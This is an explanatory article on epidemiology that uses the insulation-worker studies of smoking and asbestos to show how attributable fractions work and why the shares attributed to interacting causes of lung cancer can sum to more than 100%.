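# Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer: why the shares due to each cause add up to more than 100%

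## What it means to attribute a share of cases to a cause

Among asbestos workers who smoked, about 90% of lung-cancer deaths are attributable to smoking, and about 80% of the same deaths are attributable to asbestos. Both figures are correct, although they add up to 170%.

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders, shipyards and power stations used widely as insulation. Physicians began to report lung cancers in asbestos workers in the mid-1930s. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll published a follow-up of 113 men who had worked around the dust for at least 20 years. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with the 0.8 deaths expected from the rates for the whole male population (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019, *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*). Tobacco smoke is the more potent cause worldwide, and many asbestos workers smoked, so epidemiologists and compensation courts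 have had to work out how much of these workers' lung cancer to attribute to each exposure. They usually use a statistic called the attributable fraction, which is simple to calculate, and most of the problems come from misinterpreting the result.

### Rates and rate ratios

Death counts are hard to compare when one group is larger than another or was followed for longer. Epidemiologists therefore divide the deaths by person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year. In an example from Benichou (2007), *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, 50 people followed for two years each make 100 person-years, and if five of them fall ill, the rate is 5 per 100 person-years. Lung cancer is much rarer, so researchers usually give its rates per 100,000 person-years.

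*Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*, a training course from the US public health agency, the CDC, cites a study in which nonsmokers died of lung cancer at a rate of 7 per 100,000 person-years. The rate was 57 for people who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day and 130 for all current smokers.

A rate ratio (RR) is one rate divided by another. Current smokers in the CDC's example have a rate ratio of 130/7, or about 18.6, and the light smokers have one of about 8. The bottom number should be the rate in people without the exposure or, with two exposures, the rate in people with neither. Smoking and asbestos therefore give three rate ratios for lung cancer: RS for people who smoked but did not work with asbestos, RA for people who worked with asbestos but did not smoke, and RSA for people who did both.

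### The fraction for a single exposure

The attributable fraction is the share of cases in a group that would not have occurred in the period studied if one exposure had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. It compares the actual world with an imagined one, which *Attributable risk from distributed lag models* (2014) describes as the same population, followed in an identical situation, with only the level of exposure changed.

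Call the death rate in the exposed group I1 and the rate in the unexposed group I0. If the exposed people would have died at the rate I0 without the exposure, then the exposure added I1 − I0 to their rate. As a share of the rate they actually had, that is

(I1 − I0) / I1.

Dividing the top and the bottom by I0, and remembering that I1/I0 is the rate ratio, gives

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR.

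Suppose an exposure raises the death rate from 10 to 40 per 100,000 person-years, a rate ratio of 4. Of every 40 deaths among the exposed, 10 would have happened anyway and 30 would not. The share of deaths among the exposed attributable to the exposure is therefore 30/40, or (4 − 1)/4, which is 75%.

The share of cases that would have happened anyway is 1/RR, which shrinks as the rate ratio grows but never reaches zero. The fraction attributed to the cause therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off. It is 50% at a rate ratio of 2, 90% at 10 and 95% at 20. For the light smokers in the CDC's example, it is about 88%.

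The definition is in terms of cases, but the formula, as written here, uses rates, and the two give different answers when a disease is common. In a hypothetical cohort of Benichou's, 40 of 100 exposed people and 20 of 100 unexposed people fall ill, so half of the exposed cases are extra. If the rate in each group is constant, the rate ratio is 2.29 and the formula gives 56%. The two answers are nearly the same when few people get the disease during the study. Greenland and Robins (1988) point out in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that when the answers differ in a closed group (one that nobody leaves during the study), the rate version is too high.

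### What has to be true for the formula to work

Nobody can observe how many exposed people would have died without the exposure. The formula estimates this number from the death rate among unexposed people, and three assumptions justify the substitution.

The difference in rates has to be causal. People who see their doctors often probably have more heart disease than people who don't, so putting those two rates into the formula would attribute a fraction of heart disease to doctor visits, even though the visits don't cause it. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (2020), a methods paper, uses this example to criticize definitions that leave out causation. The causal assumption is well supported for smoking and asbestos, since each can cause lung cancer without the other.

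The groups also have to be comparable in other respects. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) gives the modern version of this condition, exchangeability, which roughly means that without the exposure, the exposed people would have had the same risk as the unexposed people. In Doll's early figures, the expected 0.8 deaths came from the whole male population. If his asbestos workers smoked more than other men, then 0.8 was too low, and some of the excess was due to tobacco. A difference as large as eleven deaths against 0.8 is hard to explain by smoking alone, but the exact fraction attributed to asbestos would change. Studies that record smoking as well as occupation can largely avoid this problem by comparing smokers with smokers.

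Finally, removing the exposure must leave everything else unchanged. Benichou lists this among the conditions for interpreting the fraction as the share of disease that could be prevented, but doubts that real programmes often meet it, because it is hard to change one risk factor without changing others. For example, a man who never took a job in insulation would have taken some other job, perhaps a dusty one.

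Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that the fraction has no clear practical meaning until someone specifies which intervention would remove the exposure, and that better data or models cannot settle this. In the CDC's figures, lung cancer killed current smokers at a rate of 130 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 19 for ex-smokers who had quit at least 20 years earlier and 7 for nonsmokers. If the current smokers had never smoked and had died at the nonsmokers' rate, about 95% of their lung-cancer deaths would not have occurred. If they had died at the long-term quitters' rate, the figure would be about 85%, though this comparison is rough because the quitters may have been lighter smokers to begin with. "Had the exposure been absent" normally means that the exposure never happened, which no programme to help people quit can achieve.

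### Two readings of "due to"

If a report attributes 75% of the cases in a group to X and all the assumptions hold, three-quarters of those cases would not have occurred without X. A reader could also take the figure to mean that X bears three-quarters of the responsibility, with a quarter left for everything else, but the formula measures only how many cases removing X would have prevented and does not divide up responsibility.

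If removing exposure X would prevent 75% of cases, the other 25% would have happened without X. Other causes may well have contributed to the 75% too, so the share due to other causes can be more than 25%. This is easy to miss with a single exposure, because the two percentages add up to 100% and seem to divide the cases between X and everything else.

The fraction attributable to X can also change while X itself stays the same, so it does not measure X's causal power. Greenland and Robins use the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that leads to severe intellectual disability only when the diet contains more than a certain amount of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population where everyone eats little phenylalanine, the fraction of such disability attributable to the gene falls towards zero, even though the gene itself has not changed.

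The 75% also need not be the share of cases in which X played some part. Greenland and Robins imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six in the last five years. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so the attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused six extra leukaemias and played no part in the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that it harmed all 24 men, but only the six latest cases would otherwise have fallen outside the 20-year window. Both explanations give the same counts, so more counting could not distinguish them; only knowledge of the biology could. Greenland and Robins call the 25% the excess fraction, and the share of cases in which the exposure played a part the etiologic fraction. The excess fraction can never be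 larger than the etiologic fraction.

The example also shows why the definition includes the words "in the period studied". A death that comes five years early counts as preventable only if the study ends within those five years. Greenland and Robins give the extreme case of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies. The disease killed all of them, but over 120 years of follow-up the fraction of their deaths attributable to rabies is zero, because they would all have died by then anyway.

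This difficulty arises in court, where a civil claimant usually has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the illness. Klebe and colleagues report persistent and strong criticism of treating a rate ratio of 2, which gives a fraction of 50%, as the point where the odds become even. This is partly because the fraction describes a population and often understates the probability that the exposure contributed to one person's disease. In the leukaemia example, where the fraction is 25%, a court using this threshold would reject the claims of all 24 men, even if the radiation had harmed every one of them.

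According to Greenland and Robins, how to divide the cost of compensation when two exposures both contributed is a legal problem rather than a scientific one. They noted in 1988 that lung-cancer patients who had both smoked and worked with asbestos usually received full compensation from the party responsible for the asbestos. Attributable fractions cannot settle whether that is fair.

The CDC's course goes further and warns that the measure may not be appropriate when several risk factors interact. This is sensible advice for beginners, because reading the shares as credit divided among causes is most misleading when the causes interact, but it is too strict if taken literally. Whether or not smoking and asbestos interact, it makes sense to ask how many deaths would not have occurred without one of them, and the answer helps anyone deciding what to remove.

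### Additive and multiplicative effects

The death rate in people with both exposures cannot be calculated from the rates in people with one or neither, so it has to be measured. Epidemiologists describe the interaction between the exposures by comparing that rate with two simple patterns.

A hypothetical disease has a rate of 10 per 100,000 person-years in people exposed to neither X nor Y. Exposure to X alone raises the rate to 30 (a rate ratio of 3), and exposure to Y alone raises it to 50 (a rate ratio of 5).

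| Group | Rate if the joint effect is additive | Rate if the joint effect is multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 10 | 10 |
| X only | 30 | 30 |
| Y only | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 70 | 150 |

The joint effect is additive when the excess risk from both causes together equals the sum of their separate excess risks. X alone adds 20 deaths per 100,000 person-years to the baseline of 10, and Y alone adds 40, so both together add 60 and the rate is 70. In rate ratios this is 3 + 5 − 1 = 7, where subtracting 1 avoids counting the baseline twice. X adds the same 20 deaths per 100,000 person-years whether or not Y is present.

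The joint effect is multiplicative when the rate ratios multiply. Here the joint ratio is 3 × 5 = 15, so the rate in people exposed to both X and Y is 150. X triples the rate in both groups, from 10 to 30 in people without Y and from 50 to 150 in people with it. The same exposure therefore adds 20 deaths in the first group and 100 in the second.

If the effects of smoking and asbestos add, RSA = RS + RA − 1, and if they multiply, RSA = RS × RA. Real data can fall between these two patterns or outside them. The patterns give similar joint rate ratios when the separate effects are small, but the difference grows quickly as the effects get larger. For example, two exposures that each multiply the risk by 9 give a joint rate ratio of 17 if their effects add and 81 if they multiply. Smoking and asbestos both have large effects, so researchers can distinguish the patterns in a large enough study.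 In the best-known one, of American insulation workers, the two exposures together raised the risk about 50-fold, compared with the roughly 15-fold increase expected if their effects had added.

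## The death rates of insulation workers, and the two fractions they give

The insulation workers belonged to a North American union, the International Association of Heat and Frost Insulators and Asbestos Workers. Between 1964 and 1979, Irving Selikoff, a physician at Mount Sinai in New York, and E. Cuyler Hammond of the American Cancer Society published a series of studies of its members. The members were well suited to this research because few left the trade and the union kept accurate records of when each man had started work.

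### From 632 men to 17,800

In 1964 Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, reported on the 632 men on the rolls of two New York and New Jersey branches at the end of 1942. They traced the men through 1962 and counted each man's time only from 20 years after his first exposure, because earlier work suggested that asbestos-related cancers seldom appear sooner. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. National death rates for white men of the same ages predicted 6.6 such deaths, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths was 6.8.

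The researchers did not know whether the dead men had smoked, so they worked out the most that smoking could explain. They estimated that if every man in the United States smoked a pack or more a day, the national lung-cancer death rate would be about 3.4 times as high. A workforce of only heavy smokers would therefore have had about 3.4 times the national rate, half the ratio they observed. This was good evidence that asbestos caused some of the deaths, but they needed each man's smoking history to find out how the effects of asbestos and smoking combined.

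In 1968, Selikoff, Hammond and Churg published results for the 370 survivors of the original group of insulation workers whose smoking histories they had. Between January 1963 and April 1967, lung cancer killed 24 of the 283 men who had smoked cigarettes regularly, compared with 2.98 expected from their smoking habits. None of the other 87 men died of it. Hammond and Selikoff (1972), in *Relation of cigarette smoking to risk of death of asbestos-associated disease*, restate the finding as two ratios. The insulation workers who smoked had eight times the risk of other cigarette smokers, and about 90 times the risk of men who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos.

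The eightfold ratio gives an asbestos share of about 88% for the doubly exposed. The smoking share could not be calculated, because it depends on the death rate of insulators who did not smoke, and that rate could not be estimated when none of them had died of lung cancer. The absence of deaths did not mean that these men were safe, since only 0.18 deaths were expected among the 87 if asbestos had no effect. If asbestos had multiplied their risk by five, the expected number would still have been only about 0.9, with roughly a 40% chance of seeing no deaths. The 1968 paper cautiously concluded that asbestos did not seem to carry an extremely high risk of lung cancer for nonsmokers, but that it might still carry some.

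To study a much larger group, Selikoff and Hammond enrolled all 17,800 members of the union in the United States and Canada on 1 January 1967. Even in this group, only two of the 2,066 men with no history of cigarette smoking had died of lung cancer by the end of 1971, and one of those two had smoked cigars and a pipe. In 1972 Hammond and Selikoff were still unsure whether insulation work raised a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer.

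### The four groups

The figures that most people now cite come from *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, which Hammond, Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published in 1979. They had followed the 17,800 men for ten years, to the end of 1976, and analysed the 12,051 who had passed the 20-year point. They knew the smoking habits of 8,220 of these men. Among them, 6,841 had smoked cigarettes regularly at some time, 891 had never smoked regularly, and the rest had presumably smoked only pipes or cigars.

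*Mortality Experience of Insulation Workers in the United States and Canada, 1943-1976*, a companion paper by Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, describes the exposure. Insulators worked with asbestos on and off. Pipe coverings usually contained about 15% asbestos, and some materials contained none. Much of the work was in the open air, though shipyard jobs could be in tight quarters. Selikoff and his colleagues estimate that the men breathed air averaging 4 to 12 fibres per millilitre, with much higher peaks. Few people measured the dust before the mid-1960s, so this estimate is partly a reconstruction.

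The same paper shows why the 20-year rule matters. Among 833 men who entered the trade in New York and New Jersey between 1943 and 1962, two died of lung cancer within 20 years of starting work, against 1.1 expected. Eight died of it in the next 15 years, against 1.8 expected. In the full cohort, the ratio of observed to expected deaths rose from about 3.5 at 15 to 19 years after first exposure to about 6 at 25 to 29 years. The 1979 results therefore describe men who had started work decades earlier, and the share attributable to asbestos would have been smaller if the researchers had studied them sooner.

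All the union's members had worked with asbestos, so Hammond and his co-authors drew their unexposed comparison group from the American Cancer Society's long-term study of a million people. They chose 73,763 white men who had no more than a high-school education, did not farm, and had worked around dust, fumes, vapours, gases, chemicals or radiation. These men resembled the insulators more closely than the general population did. Their follow-up ended in September 1972, more than four years before the insulators' did. Lung-cancer rates were rising nationally, so the researchers adjusted the comparison rates upwards to allow for the missing years.

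| Group | Lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 person-years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11.3 | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 58.4 | 5.17 (RA) |
| Smoking only | 122.6 | 10.85 (RS) |
| Both | 601.6 | 53.24 (RSA) |

The rates are age-standardized, so each is the rate the group would have had if its members had the same mix of ages as all the insulators. The causes of death come from death certificates. *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, a teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University, reproduces the same table from a 1984 medical journal, with the rates rounded to 11, 58, 123 and 602.

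The joint ratio of 53.24 is close to the product of the two separate ratios (about 56) and far above the additive figure of about 15.

### Two fractions for the same deaths

The attributable fractions for the doubly exposed come straight from this table. To find the share of their deaths attributable to smoking, take away the smoking and leave the asbestos. The men would then have been nonsmoking insulators, with a rate ratio of 5.17 instead of 53.24:

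smoking share = (53.24 − 5.17) / 53.24 = 90%.

For the asbestos share, take away the asbestos and leave the smoking. The men would then have been ordinary smokers, with a rate ratio of 10.85:

asbestos share = (53.24 − 10.85) / 53.24 = 80%.

The two shares add up to 170%. Taking away both exposures would have left the men with a rate ratio of 1:

joint attributable fraction = (53.24 − 1) / 53.24 = 98%.

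So 98% of these deaths would not have occurred without the two exposures, yet the separate shares add up to 72 percentage points more than that. Splitting the death rate of the doubly exposed into four parts shows where the extra 72 points come from. The first part is the background rate among men with neither exposure, 11.3 per 100,000. The second is what asbestos adds for men who do not smoke, 58.4 − 11.3 = 47.1, and the third is what smoking adds for men who do not work with asbestos, 122.6 − 11.3 = 111.3. These three parts total 169.7, but the doubly exposed died at a rate of 601.6. The remaining 431.9 is the fourth part, which appears only when both exposures are present.

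| Part of the rate | Rate ratio units | Deaths per 100,000 person-years | Share of the total | Prevented by removing smoking? | Prevented by removing asbestos? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 11.3 | 2% | No | No |
| Asbestos alone | 4.17 | 47.1 | 8% | No | Yes |
| Smoking alone | 9.85 | 111.3 | 18.5% | Yes | No |
| Needs both | 38.2 | 431.9 | 72% | Yes | Yes |

On these figures, of every 1,000 lung-cancer deaths among men exposed to both smoking and asbestos, about 19 are due to background risk, 78 to asbestos alone, 185 to smoking alone and 718 to the combination of the two. Without smoking, the 185 and the 718 would not have occurred, a total of 903 deaths, or 90%. Without asbestos, the 78 and the 718 would not have occurred, a total of 796, or 80%. Both totals include the same 718 deaths because removing either exposure would have prevented them. Adding 903 and 796 gives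 1,699, and subtracting the 718 once leaves 981, which is the joint fraction of 98%.

The four parts describe rates, so nobody could use them to pick out the 718 men from a list of 1,000. Klebe and colleagues hold that the extra effect of combining the two carcinogens, here the 72%, cannot by definition be divided between them. The calculation above leaves it undivided, counting all of it under smoking when smoking is removed and all of it under asbestos when asbestos is removed.

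The two shares are close together because most of each consists of the same deaths. The teaching page from VCU includes a question about whether tobacco or asbestos is associated with more lung cancer. For men with only one of the exposures, the answer is clearly tobacco, since smoking adds 111 deaths per 100,000 person-years and asbestos adds 47. For men with both, smoking still has the larger share, but only by 90% to 80%.

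### Which rates the fractions depend on

The rate in men with neither exposure does not affect either of the single fractions. All three rate ratios have that rate as their bottom number, so it cancels out:

smoking share = (601.6 − 58.4) / 601.6

asbestos share = (601.6 − 122.6) / 601.6.

Neither line uses the 11.3, the background rate in men with neither exposure. This helps, because lung cancer is rare in these men and their rate is hard to measure precisely. If the true rate were twice as high, at 22.6, the three ratios would fall by half, to about 2.6, 5.4 and 26.6, but the shares would still be 90% and 80%. The joint fraction would fall from 98% to 96%, and the total would divide differently into its four parts.

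The smoking share comes from comparing insulators who smoked with insulators who never did, so it needs no outside comparison group. Its weakness is that few insulators had never smoked. The asbestos share comes from comparing insulators who smoked with smokers in the American Cancer Society's study. Its main weakness is that the two groups of smokers may have differed in ways other than asbestos exposure.

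If the insulators had smoked more heavily than the comparison men, the extra cigarettes would have caused some of their excess deaths, and 80% would be too high a share for asbestos. Suppose comparison smokers with the same habits as the insulators would have had a death rate 50% higher, 184 instead of 122.6. The asbestos share would then fall to 69% and the sum of the two shares to 160%. The sum would fall to 100% only if their rate were about 543, more than four times the observed rate.

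Such a large error is unlikely, judging by how much the insulators' death rates varied with the amount they smoked. Compared with men who had neither exposure, insulators who smoked less than a pack a day had a rate ratio of 50.8, and those who smoked a pack or more had a ratio of 87.4, only 1.7 times as high. Former smokers had a ratio of 36.6. The share of deaths attributable to smoking ranges from 85% for former smokers to 94% for the heaviest smokers, so the overall figure of 90% is an average across different smoking histories.

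### How much rests on four deaths

*Insulation, Asbestos, Smoking Habits, and Lung Cancer Cell Types* (Muscat, Stellman and Wynder, 1995) lists 276 lung-cancer cases from the 1979 study, only four of them in nonsmokers. Other accounts of the study also report four nonsmokers but give a total of 272 from death certificates. The totals differ by four, so the smaller one may leave out the nonsmokers. The choice of total hardly affects the fractions, but a different number of nonsmoker deaths would change them a good deal, because the asbestos-only rate of 58.4 is calculated entirely from those deaths.

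The usual way to express the uncertainty in a small count is a Poisson interval, which assumes that the deaths occur independently. An observed count of four has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 10.2, meaning that a count of four would not be very surprising if the long-run average for a group like this were anywhere in that range. Scaling the ratio of 5.17 up and down in the same proportion, and holding the other rates fixed, gives the following results.

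| | Low end | As observed | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos-only rate ratio | 1.4 | 5.17 | 13.2 |
| Smoking share | 97% | 90% | 75% |
| Asbestos share | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sum | 177% | 170% | 155% |
| Part that needs both | 79% | 72% | 57% |

The true asbestos-only ratio could thus be barely above 1 or higher than the ratio for smoking, and the sum would still be far above 100%. The sum is higher if asbestos does little harm to nonsmokers, because almost all the deaths among smoking insulators would then have been avoided had the men never smoked, which makes the smoking share larger. The asbestos share stays the same because it depends only on how much asbestos raises the death rate among smokers.

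The death rate among the doubly exposed is less uncertain in this respect, because it is based on well over 200 deaths. Chance could have shifted it by only about 12% in either direction, which would put the asbestos share between 77% and 82%.

Errors can also arise when doctors record the wrong cause on a death certificate. This was an easy mistake to make with insulators, because asbestos also causes cancers of the membranes around the lungs and abdomen. When Hammond and his co-authors used the best medical evidence they could find for each man, the number of lung-cancer deaths among men with known smoking habits rose from 272 to 314, and the number among never-smokers rose from four to five. Since both groups gained deaths, the smoking share would remain close to 90%.

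Smoking histories can be wrong too. Berry and colleagues, who studied British asbestos factory workers, checked the histories of 12 people who had said in 1971 that they had never smoked. Information collected after their deaths indicated that four of them were smokers or former smokers. If one of the four insulators had really been a smoker, the asbestos-only ratio would fall to about 3.9 and the smoking share would rise to about 93%. If instead one never-smoker had been wrongly recorded as a smoker, the ratio would rise to about 6.5 and the share would fall to 88%.

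The researchers never learned the smoking habits of about a third of the men past the 20-year point. Early results from Hammond and Selikoff allow a rough check on whether these men differed from the rest. Over the first five years of follow-up of the whole cohort, lung cancer killed 77 of the men with no smoking history on file, 5.8 times the number expected from national rates. For the men who had given a history, the ratio was 4.4. Leaving out the men without histories may therefore have made insulation work look slightly safer than it was, but the difference is too small to undermine the main result.

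Published accounts of the 1979 study also give slightly different ratios for the asbestos-only group. The 5.17 in the table is one age-standardized rate divided by another. Dividing the four deaths by the number expected among these men gives 5.33. Muscat and colleagues print 5.7, which matches four deaths divided by an expected number rounded to 0.7. With any of these ratios, the smoking share is between 89% and 90%.

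The study's main weakness was that it had too few deaths among insulators who had never smoked. A 2013 follow-up, which Klebe and colleagues summarize, gives a ratio of 3.6 (interval 1.7 to 7.6) for never-smoking insulators without asbestosis, which is scarring of the lungs from asbestos.

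## Why the same death counts under both causes, and when the sum passes 100%

Based on the insulators' figures, about 718 of every 1,000 lung-cancer deaths count toward both the smoking share and the asbestos share. Counting them in both is correct because a death can depend on several causes at once. Epidemiologists usually explain this with a model that Kenneth Rothman, an American epidemiologist, published in 1976.

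### Sufficient causes and their components

Rothman defined a cause as any act, event or state of nature that, alone or together with other causes, starts or permits a sequence of events ending in the effect. He called a cause sufficient if it inevitably produces the effect (quoted in Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2020, *Educational note: types of causes*). Smoking is not sufficient, since many smokers never get lung cancer, and neither is asbestos.

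Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease. "Minimal" means that the set cannot produce the disease if any of its members, called component causes, is missing. In one of their examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later that person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail may all belong to the same sufficient cause. If so, either a handrail or better shoes would have prevented the fracture.

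Another person might break a hip in a car crash, without any ice. A disease can therefore have many sufficient causes, and the same component can belong to several of them. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces this idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. He argued that what people call a cause is often one necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough to produce the result, though other sets could have produced it too.

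Rothman's model and the attributable fraction are used to answer different questions. *Unraveling Causality*, a 2025 review of epidemiological methods, distinguishes "what if?" from "why does it happen?". Comparing rates with and without an exposure can answer the first, while the second is the question behind sufficient causes. The model helps explain how both shares can be so large, but calculating the two shares for the insulators doesn't require it.

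### Four kinds of set

Nobody has a full list of the sufficient causes of lung cancer, but they can be sorted by whether they include smoking and asbestos. If neither exposure ever prevents the disease, there are four kinds:

- sets that include neither exposure
- sets that include smoking but not asbestos
- sets that include asbestos but not smoking
- sets that include both

Every set also contains other components, such as inherited susceptibility, and most of them are unknown. They explain why, of two men with the same job and the same smoking habits, one can get lung cancer and the other not.

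A man who neither smokes nor works with asbestos can get lung cancer only through a set of causes that includes neither. A smoker who has never worked with asbestos can also get it through a set that includes smoking but not asbestos, and a nonsmoking insulator can also get it through a set that includes asbestos but not smoking. Only a man with both exposures can complete a set that needs both, so his risk includes a part that none of the other groups have.

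This also explains why asbestos did more harm among smokers. It raised the insulators' death rate by 47 per 100,000 person-years among men who had never smoked, and by 479 among men who had. The fibres were presumably the same, but among smokers they could complete two kinds of set instead of one. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that the strength of a cause depends on how common the other causes it acts with are in the population. The attributable fraction doesn't show the difference between smokers and non-smokers, because asbestos accounts for about 80% of the deaths in both groups.

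### A cohort with 35 cases

Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine 1,000 people followed for ten years. If all of them both smoked and worked with asbestos, 35 would get lung cancer. If they only smoked, 10 would, and if they only worked with asbestos, 5 would. With neither exposure, one would.

Suppose neither exposure ever prevents the disease, and there are no cases that smoking alone and asbestos alone would each have caused. Then one of the 35 cases is due to background factors. Asbestos would have caused another 4 (5 − 1) without smoking, and smoking would have caused another 9 (10 − 1) without asbestos. The remaining 21 would not have occurred without both exposures.

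If nobody had smoked, the 9 and the 21 would not have occurred. That is 30 cases out of 35, or 86%. If nobody had worked with asbestos, the 4 and the 21 would not have occurred, which is 25 out of 35, or 71%. The two shares add up to 157%. (Pearce and Greenland give the second share as 61% and the sum as 147%, both in the accepted manuscript and in the journal, but this is a slip in the arithmetic.)

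Removing both exposures would prevent 34 of the 35 cases, or 97%. The shares for smoking and asbestos add up to more than that because, as with the insulators, each case that needed both exposures counts under both causes.

A lung cancer could need both smoking and asbestos even if the two exposures were decades apart. Pearce and Greenland suggest that smoking might act at an early stage of the cancer and asbestos at a later one. Someone could then develop lung cancer because they smoked from age 18 to 20 and worked with asbestos from 45 to 65.

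### What the sum measures

A case "needed" an exposure if removing that exposure alone would have prevented the case. Each case counts once for every exposure it needed, so the sum of the shares is the average number of exposures needed per case. In the cohort of 1,000, one case needed neither exposure, 13 needed one and 21 needed both. The 35 cases therefore needed 13 + 42 = 55 exposures in total, an average of 1.57 per case. Likewise, the insulators' 170% means that deaths among those with both exposures needed an average of 1.7 exposures each.

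An average of this kind can reach 2 with two exposures, and it can go higher with more. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of the shares attributable to various causes has no upper limit. The sum can pass 100% even when no single share is large. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates that attribute 39.1% of the world's deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8%.

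The sum is highest when every case needs every cause on the list. Rothman and Greenland use the example of an electric light, which comes on only if the switch is on, the power supply is working, the wiring is sound and the bulb is good. Without any one of these, the light never comes on. The fraction attributable to each is therefore 100%, and the four fractions add up to 400%. In general, suppose a disease has n causes and cannot occur unless all of them are present. If its rate with all n present is I, its rate with any one missing is zero, and the fraction attributable to each cause is

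(I − 0) / I = 100%.

If every case needs all n causes, the shares add up to n times 100%. The sum cannot be higher, because no case can need more than n causes.

### Causes that score 100%

Even a weak cause has a share of 100% if it is a component of every sufficient cause. For example, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis is not sufficient, since many infected people never fall ill, but *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that it must be part of every set of causes that leads to the disease. All tuberculosis is therefore attributable to the bacterium, and some of the same cases can also be attributed to overcrowding, alcohol and other factors.

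Rothman and Greenland's best example is yellow shanks, a poultry trait in which the lower legs are yellow. It occurs only in birds of certain strains, and only if they eat yellow corn. One farmer keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn. Only one strain gets yellow legs, so the farmer considers the trait genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others. Only the birds on yellow corn get yellow legs, so this farmer attributes the trait to diet.

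Each farmer has correctly found what makes the difference on that farm. But every yellow-legged bird on either farm needed both the genes and the corn, so 100% of the cases are attributable to genes and 100% to diet. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the causation between the two. Heritability, which is supposed to measure the inherited fraction of a disease, has the same problem as the farmers' conclusions. It depends on what varies in the population studied, so a gene that everyone carries does not affect it, even if the disease cannot occur without that gene.

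A category can also reach 100% simply by being broad. In 1960, a claim that as much as 90% of cancer was due to environmental factors got a lot of publicity. Rothman and Greenland object that if "environment" covers everything that is not genetic, then some environmental factor must be part of every sufficient cause, and the correct figure is 100% for any disease. They argue that the same is true of genes, even for people killed by lightning, since inherited traits can affect who is outdoors in a storm, though they admit this example may seem stretched. A figure of 100% for "the environment" is of little use in deciding what to do about cancer, because nobody can remove the environment. The shares for cigarettes and asbestos are smaller but more informative, because it is possible to remove them.

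### The condition for passing 100%

For two exposures, the sum depends on only three numbers. The smoking share among the doubly exposed is (RSA − RA)/RSA, which is the same as 1 − RA/RSA. The asbestos share is 1 − RS/RSA. Adding them gives

sum of the shares = 2 − (RA + RS) / RSA.

This is greater than 1, meaning 100%, when the fraction on the right is less than 1, and so exactly when

RSA > RA + RS.

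For the sum to pass 100%, the rate in people with both exposures must be higher than the rates in the two singly exposed groups combined. Among the insulators, the rate ratios are 5.17 for asbestos alone and 10.85 for smoking alone, which add up to 16.02. The ratio for both exposures is 53.24, more than three times that sum. In Pearce and Greenland's cohort, the single-exposure ratios are 5 and 10, which add up to 15, and the joint ratio is 35.

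If the effects are purely additive, RSA = RA + RS − 1. This is always 1 short of the threshold, so the sum can never reach 100%. Substituting it into the formula gives

sum of the shares = 2 − (RSA + 1) / RSA = 1 − 1/RSA,

which is the joint attributable fraction. With additive effects, then, the shares really are separate slices, and the only part missing from the total is the background.

If the effects multiply, RSA = RA × RS, and the formula becomes

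sum of the shares = 2 − 1/RA − 1/RS.

The sum passes 100% when 1/RA + 1/RS is less than 1. Two exposures that each double the risk give exactly 100%. If one exposure raises the risk by half (a ratio of 1.5), the other must have a ratio above 3. When one ratio is large, the other can be small. If smoking has a ratio of 10.85 and its effect multiplies with that of another exposure, the other exposure only has to raise the risk by a little over 10% for the two shares to total more than 100%.

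The sum can pass 100% even when the effects do not multiply. In the cohort with 35 cases, multiplicative effects would have produced a joint ratio of 50, but the sum is already well over 100% at a ratio of 35. Rothman and Greenland give an example in which the effects do multiply, using hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 per 100,000 person-years in people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 in people who only drink, 4 in people who only smoke and 12 in people who do both. Among people who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol, which adds up to 142%.

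The following table shows what happens when the combined effect falls between the additive and multiplicative patterns, or just below both. It uses the same hypothetical disease as before, with death rates of 10 per 100,000 person-years with neither exposure, 30 with X alone and 50 with Y alone. Only the rate in people with both exposures changes from row to row.

| Death rate with both | X share | Y share | Sum of the shares | Joint attributable fraction |
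|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (less than additive) | 17% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 70 (additive) | 29% | 57% | 86% | 86% |
| 75 | 33% | 60% | 93% | 87% |
| 80 (the threshold, 30 + 50) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 150 (multiplicative) | 67% | 80% | 147% | 93% |

At a rate of 75, the shares add up to 93%, but removing both exposures would prevent only 87% of deaths, so the shares overlap even though their sum is below 100%. At 80, the shares total exactly 100%, although an eighth of the deaths would have happened without either exposure. A sum above 100% therefore proves that the shares overlap, but a sum of 100% or less does not rule it out.

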